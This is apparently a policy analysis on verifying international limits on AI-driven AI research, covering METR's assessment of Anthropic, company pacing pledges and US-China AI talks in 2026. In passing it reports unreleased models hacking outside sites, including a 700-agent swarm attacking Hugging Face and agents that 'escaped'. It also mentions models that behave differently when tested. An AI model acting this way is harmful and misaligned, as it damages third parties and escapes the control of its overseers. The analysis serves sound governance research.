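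*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

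| How METR analysed the index | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

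To check a limit on automated research, evaluators would also need to know how much of the speed-up came from AI, because a laboratory that doubled its pace by hiring better researchers would not have broken the limit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. That guess is much less certain than the evidence that progress sped up.

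Asking the researchers may not settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

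The missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A foreign government would particularly want to check that finding, but would have to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help others do the same. But this makes restraint harder to demonstrate, since the evidence that would best convince a rival could also help it catch up.

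### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under 2x. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97x.

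In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Its policy counts a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

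A securities filing is more credible than an ordinary company statement because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. In Fearon's terms, the filing ties the company's hands. But Anthropic was disclosing acceleration rather than restraint, and a company preparing to sell shares may benefit from appearing to move fast. An international limit based on a similar threshold would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot check what a developer expects.

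### What a foreign government could learn

People without inside access mostly underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did.

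Mowshowitz thinks the result was predictable anyway, and notes that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. A foreign intelligence agency that studied company documents might have made a better estimate than one that relied on public tests, but it would have had to trust the company's figure. Spies might learn more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that espionage, including cyber operations, could give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers.

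METR's published figures would not be precise enough to enforce a limit either. If two countries agreed to keep research below 1.5 times its 2025 speed, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would be consistent with both compliance and a large violation. The measurement also relied on about a year of results, so a state that doubled its research speed would gain an extra year of progress before anyone could produce a similar estimate.

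China would also have to trust METR, an American nonprofit. The United States would want evaluators it trusted to do a comparable study of Chinese developers. A joint team could examine the full evidence only if companies were willing to show a foreign government the kind of information that Anthropic would not show its competitors.

### Checking declared work

Researchers have looked for ways to verify AI rules without exposing so much. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the party trying to show compliance the "prover" and the party checking it the "verifier." *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms and lists four things the verifier must confirm: that declared models and their outputs came from the stated computations, that they have the required properties, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that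 no large hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips exist.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent methods, which the next table applies to automated research.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Forbidden uses that staff know about | Could start soon | Whatever staff disclose |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of how staff use AI | Could start soon | Whatever staff disclose |
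| National intelligence | Undeclared work or sites | Already in use | Anything the agency obtains |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work explains a site's activity | Technical problems unsolved | Code and data needed to repeat the work |
| Devices on the network between chips | Code and data that chips exchange | Needs design and testing | Code, data and models, if protection fails |
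| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Some exist, but security problems remain | Code, data and models, if protection fails |

These methods are meant for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. They might detect a large fleet of research agents, but a few agents could make an important discovery with far less compute. Baker and colleagues think only the network devices and chip features might allow checks on small-scale work, and neither is ready for that use.

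Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation could make the programmes less useful. If a project that once needed 200 researchers needed only 20, far fewer people could report it.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI research from other work. The same model on the same chips might write software for a bank in the morning and code for training its successor in the afternoon. Power use alone would probably not show which it was doing, so a person or trusted program would have to examine the work.

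Harack and colleagues propose a way to do this without showing the work to a rival:

1. Approved hardware in a state's data center produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but lets the state prove later that it has not changed the data.
2. The state sends the data to a neutral data center that both sides have built, inspected and secured.
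3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, then run agreed or secret tests on them.
4. The other side receives only the results.

A test of a 90-day waiting period, for instance, could search for records of the new model working on its successor during those 90 days. The method would protect secrets only as well as the neutral data center did, and the data center would hold some of the most valuable information in both countries.

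Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They think the network devices might take only a few months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside AI chips would take years, partly because outsiders cannot check a finished advanced chip's entire structure without destroying it.

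This work also needs governments that want it to succeed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong support from key decision-makers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification could let both countries pace automated development without naively trusting each other. Harack's *AI Verification* (April 2026) makes a similar case for tools that would not require states or companies to expose their secrets. But states have rejected inspections to protect secrets before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors might have learned the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

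### Rules built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would enforce rules as well as check them. A separate processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would verifiably report what the chip had done and could block work that broke an agreed rule. In principle, it could stop a new model from running at scale until a waiting period ended. Allowing the model to write business software while blocking AI research would be much harder.

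*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways rivals could come to trust such a device. They could adapt existing security hardware, although it was not designed to resist hostile states. They could design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. All three approaches would still need a secure enclosure.

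Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only one device were compromised, they would be much less likely to find it, and that one might be enough to leak a powerful model.

The full system is still a proposal, though companies already use some of its components commercially. Another problem is that older chips would lack the device. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If American compute grew 2.5 times a year and every new chip carried the device, that older stock would make up about 6 percent of the total after three years. Its absolute size would fall only as chips wore out, so governments would have to register and monitor the older chips.

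### Why hidden projects are the hardest to rule out

A state can invite inspectors into a declared data center, but it cannot prove to them that it has no others. Harack and colleagues list this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Devices on chips and networks help only if inspectors know where the chips are, or can at least account for every chip that left the factory.

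A state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation its rivals were least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting forbidden research at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project, a careful cheat would choose the hidden project and face a 30 percent chance of detection.

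Using several independent methods would improve the odds of finding a secret project. Three methods that each had a 30 percent chance would have a combined chance of 66 percent, and six would have 88 percent. The combined chance would be lower if the methods shared a weakness. For example, a project with very few staff would be harder to discover through whistleblowers, interviews and human spies.

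Automated research could make hidden projects more practical because they would need fewer people and, as algorithms improved, fewer chips. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. They conclude that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

Current chip counts are not nearly precise enough for that. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale work starts at a few thousand chips. China would also struggle to rule out a secret American project, because the United States has far more chips and could hide one among them. A government that relied on a limit today would have to accept that its rival might have hundreds of thousands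 of unaccounted-for chips, and judge how much automated research those chips could run.

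## Pacing pledges and US-China talks in 2026

Governments cannot yet verify most limits on automated AI research, but in 2026 some of the companies doing that research began asking for limits. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, though neither government promised to slow down.

The companies mostly called for pacing rather than a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) points out that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. A company can therefore easily endorse the general idea, because doing so doesn't commit it to slowing down by any particular amount.

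### What the companies offered

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It needed nobody's consent to withdraw them, so a foreign government that relied on them would have had no recourse.

The next pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had hacked other organisations' sites. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both companies stopped training their new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). These pauses suggest that the companies feared another accident. A state seeking dominance would also want AI that obeyed it, so the pauses are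 not evidence about American ambitions.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but neither began a formal pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown, as Goldstein and Salib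 (2026) note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

In his September essay, Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could welcome the extra safety and still conclude that the United States planned to stay ahead.

Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The plan sets out five principles for American law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen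 the wait.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days immediately and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain.

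| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. They assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement, however small, and keep doing so as AI progress accelerates. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate slightly understates the effect.

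If the United States is six months ahead, a two-month delay would use up a third of its lead, and a two-week delay about a twelfth. It would lose even that much only if every leading American developer waited, and only Anthropic has said it will. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost the company much.

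### Whether a company can speak for its government

CSET's warning that a company's signals may not reflect its government's intentions fits 2026 well. On September 8, four days before Amodei's first essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

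Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motive, a legal waiting period would still slow the company's own research. But a foreign government can see from his criticism that people close to the president oppose the plan. Until Congress passes a similar measure, the plan is evidence only of what one company wants.

The Trump administration has restricted American models in other ways. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the administration built a secret "de facto licensing system" for frontier models during 2026. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt.

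The Center for American Progress argues that this reversal by an administration hostile to regulation may create an opening for talks with China. But it is a poor signal of restraint, because rivals can see a model withdrawn from sale but cannot read secret rules. The known restrictions also concern releases, and a state seeking dominance might gladly keep its best models at home while continuing to improve them.

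Company warnings may change rivals' beliefs about the danger of AI more than their beliefs about American intentions. In the RAND model, a country that would gain 12 from racing and estimates the shared harm at 20 must be 60 percent confident that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. If new evidence doubles its estimate of the harm to 40, it needs only 30 percent confidence. China could therefore become more willing to hold back without thinking any better of American intentions.

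Helen Toner, who runs CSET, argues that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it is observing and how it is responding, starting with the Hugging Face attack. Evidence of the attack is more persuasive than a chief executive's essay because the attack had a victim outside OpenAI and embarrassed the company that had to disclose it.

### How China responded

Chinese officials have endorsed human control of AI without accepting American proposals to slow its development. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing set up, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI "always under human control". But Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to Lim and Kok.

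Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, put the objection more bluntly, warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

Shortly before the September talks, a CCTV post also set two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to separate security threats from technological competition. The second was for Washington to prove that any rules worked on its own companies by investigating those companies, publishing the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and submitting the companies to outside audits. The post singled out Anthropic.

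The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, because the audits are more than a year away and depend on one state's law, and the federal framework remains secret.

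The first condition may be harder to meet. Washington defends its chip controls as security measures, while Beijing calls them economic suppression. Amodei's plan raises the same dispute because it combines coordination with China and continued export controls. It comes with support for three bills on chip controls, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. To Beijing, an American slowdown combined with tighter limits on China could look like a way for the US to keep its lead more safely.

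China still has a selfish reason to want American companies to pace their AI development. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party thinks it can control its own laboratories and worries more about an American company releasing an uncontrollable model under commercial pressure. This is speculation about the party's private views, but it would explain why Beijing agreed to talks while attacking the company that was calling loudest for a slowdown.

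Experts who follow the talks were cautiously positive about a narrow arrangement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require strategic trust, only accepting that both countries share weaknesses. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said China regards Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. These comments concern incidents and the rivalry in general, so they do not show how Beijing would respond to a firm American offer to slow down.

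### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. By then, official engagement on AI safety had been stalled for about two years.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York on September 20. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. On the Chinese side, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, has one sentence on the subject, which mentions only dialogues on "AI-related issues".

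Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to create an AI dialogue, with a session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), uses the term "artificial intelligence".

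The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's insistence on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

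That remark weakens any reassurance from the summit. Trump had an obvious occasion to say he would accept limits on the American lead, but he cited the lead as a reason to avoid them. Wanting to lead is, however, far from wanting to subjugate anyone.

American specialists had modest hopes for the next round. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test a system that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, could improve safety without binding limits. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary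 data.

Bessent's speech in New York on November 10 followed this narrower approach. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he said the two countries would continue to compete and should have no illusions about their differences.

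After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent described a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met.

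| Occasion | What the governments agreed | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing formal on AI | Whether to hold an official dialogue |
| New York, September 20 | To continue talking about AI | How an alert system would work |
| Washington, September 23–25 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Human involvement in major military actions, by Bessent's account | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |

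None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, how much compute it builds or how capable its models become. The Shenzhen understanding is also a promise about use, so a state with a decisive strategic advantage could follow it by having a human order each attack. Neither side can see whether a human or an AI made a decision inside the other's command system, and either could abandon the rule without warning.

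The alert channel could still make preventive action less likely. If American AI agents escaped again and attacked a Chinese network, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. This would work only if Chinese officials answered and believed the warning. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

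As of early December, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to discuss there, so they will have less time for AI.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Bessent refused to pause on the grounds that China would not. An offer to stop only if China did would answer that objection, but a state that expected a refusal could make such an offer without intending to stop. The Baruch Plan left a similar doubt about American intentions, because the United States would have given up its bombs only after other countries accepted the control system.

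Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If it pauses alone for three months while China continues at its old pace, its lead falls to three months. If both countries pause for three months, the lead stays at six. The unilateral pause is therefore stronger evidence about American aims, because a state seeking dominance would not want to give up half its lead. The joint pause, however, gives both countries the same extra time for safety work.

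The unilateral pause is also more dangerous for an honest state, because China would use the three months to catch up if it were seeking dominance. As in Kydd's model, the first step cannot be too small or too large. A two-week pause would probably be too short to persuade anyone, while a pause longer than the pausing country's lead could let the other country overtake it.

Lifland favours a combination of the two. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

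Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If Amodei is right, the United States could do the necessary safety work without losing its lead, and it has less reason to reassure anyone.

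Any of these pauses would be easy to reverse. A company can resume a training run within days, and from a better position if its research continued during the pause. A rival would need inspectors or embedded evaluators to notice the restart quickly. A pause written into law would last longer if repealing it required a vote, but a government could also stop enforcing it. In a joint pause, each country is also deterred from cheating because it knows the other will resume if it finds out.

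### A deal that leaves China second

Any deal that slows both countries equally, including a joint pause, preserves the leader's advantage. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in October that China will not agree to pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China's AI industry would be to tighten controls on chips and rented compute.

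The RAND payoffs from earlier show why the threat might work. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of winning the race, and the shared danger of racing lowers each country's payoff by 10. China then expects (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 40) - 10 = 48 from racing. A deal that guaranteed it second place would remove the danger but give it only 40, so it would refuse. If throttling cut its chance of winning to 10 percent, it would expect only 36 from racing and would do better to accept the deal.

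With these invented figures, a deal is also possible without any threat. The United States expects 72 from racing before it throttles China. If the two countries agreed to a pace that left China a 30 percent chance of coming first, China would get 58 and the United States 82. Both would do better than by racing because they would avoid the shared danger, and the same is true for any agreed chance for China between about 13 and 47 percent.

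With throttling, the United States' expected payoff from racing rises to 84, so it would reject any deal that gave China more than about a 27 percent chance. In this example, the threat of throttling makes China accept worse terms and makes the United States less willing to offer good ones. A Chinese official who did the same calculation might well see the threat as part of a bid for dominance.

Washington may also have little left to threaten China with. It has already restricted the newest chips and much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200 while it built up its own chip industry. Chips already in China's data centers would keep working under new restrictions, and China could retaliate with its rare-earth controls.

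The threat of controls can persuade Beijing to make a deal only if Beijing believes that Washington would relax them afterward. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts a middle path. That uncertainty makes an American promise to relax the controls harder to believe.

Despite these objections, Goldstein and Salib's starting point still holds: China has little reason to sign an agreement that slows both countries but keeps the United States ahead. An offer to let China catch up in chips, or to give it the leading US models, would avoid this problem but end the American lead. If China signed only because of a threat, its consent would be little evidence of its aims, but the limits in the deal could still make both countries safer.

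### The strictest design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, wants to stop the AI race before anyone wins it. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Lifland suggests it as one of two models for a deal with China.

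Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. This limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold for training runs in the revoked US executive order of 2023, and about 290 H100 chips could reach it in 100 days. Members would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at monitored sites. They would outlaw research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

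| Proposal | Who would have to slow down | What a state seeking dominance would lose | How fast the state or company could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One company | Almost nothing | At once |
| A 60-to-90-day wait in American law | American frontier developers | About two months of its lead | Months by repeal, or sooner by not enforcing it |
| A unilateral American pause | All American AI developers | The lead, if the pause lasts long enough | Days |
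| MIRI's draft treaty | Every member state | Its route to dominance through more advanced AI | Days to restart training, though inspectors would notice at monitored sites |

The treaty comes closest to answering China's complaint about permanent second place. China would still have weaker models and fewer chips, but no American company would be allowed to use that lead to build superintelligence. For a government that fears subjugation, this is much better than staying behind while the United States builds it first.

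Secret projects would be harder to rule out under this limit than under any looser one. Outside estimates of China's smuggled compute are uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents, and a forbidden run could need only a few hundred. Secret improvements in algorithms would further reduce the number needed, which is partly why the draft restricts research as well as training. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make their limits less effective.

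Leaving the treaty would also favour the country with more hardware. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, and under the draft it could keep using its chips to run existing models. If it expelled the inspectors and restarted training, it would still have that advantage. China might therefore want the United States to remove or disable some of its chips before China signs.

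The researchers who drafted the treaty concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and the talks so far support that view. In September the United States and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, while the draft would require them to open their data centers to inspectors and forbid much of the research their leading companies now do.
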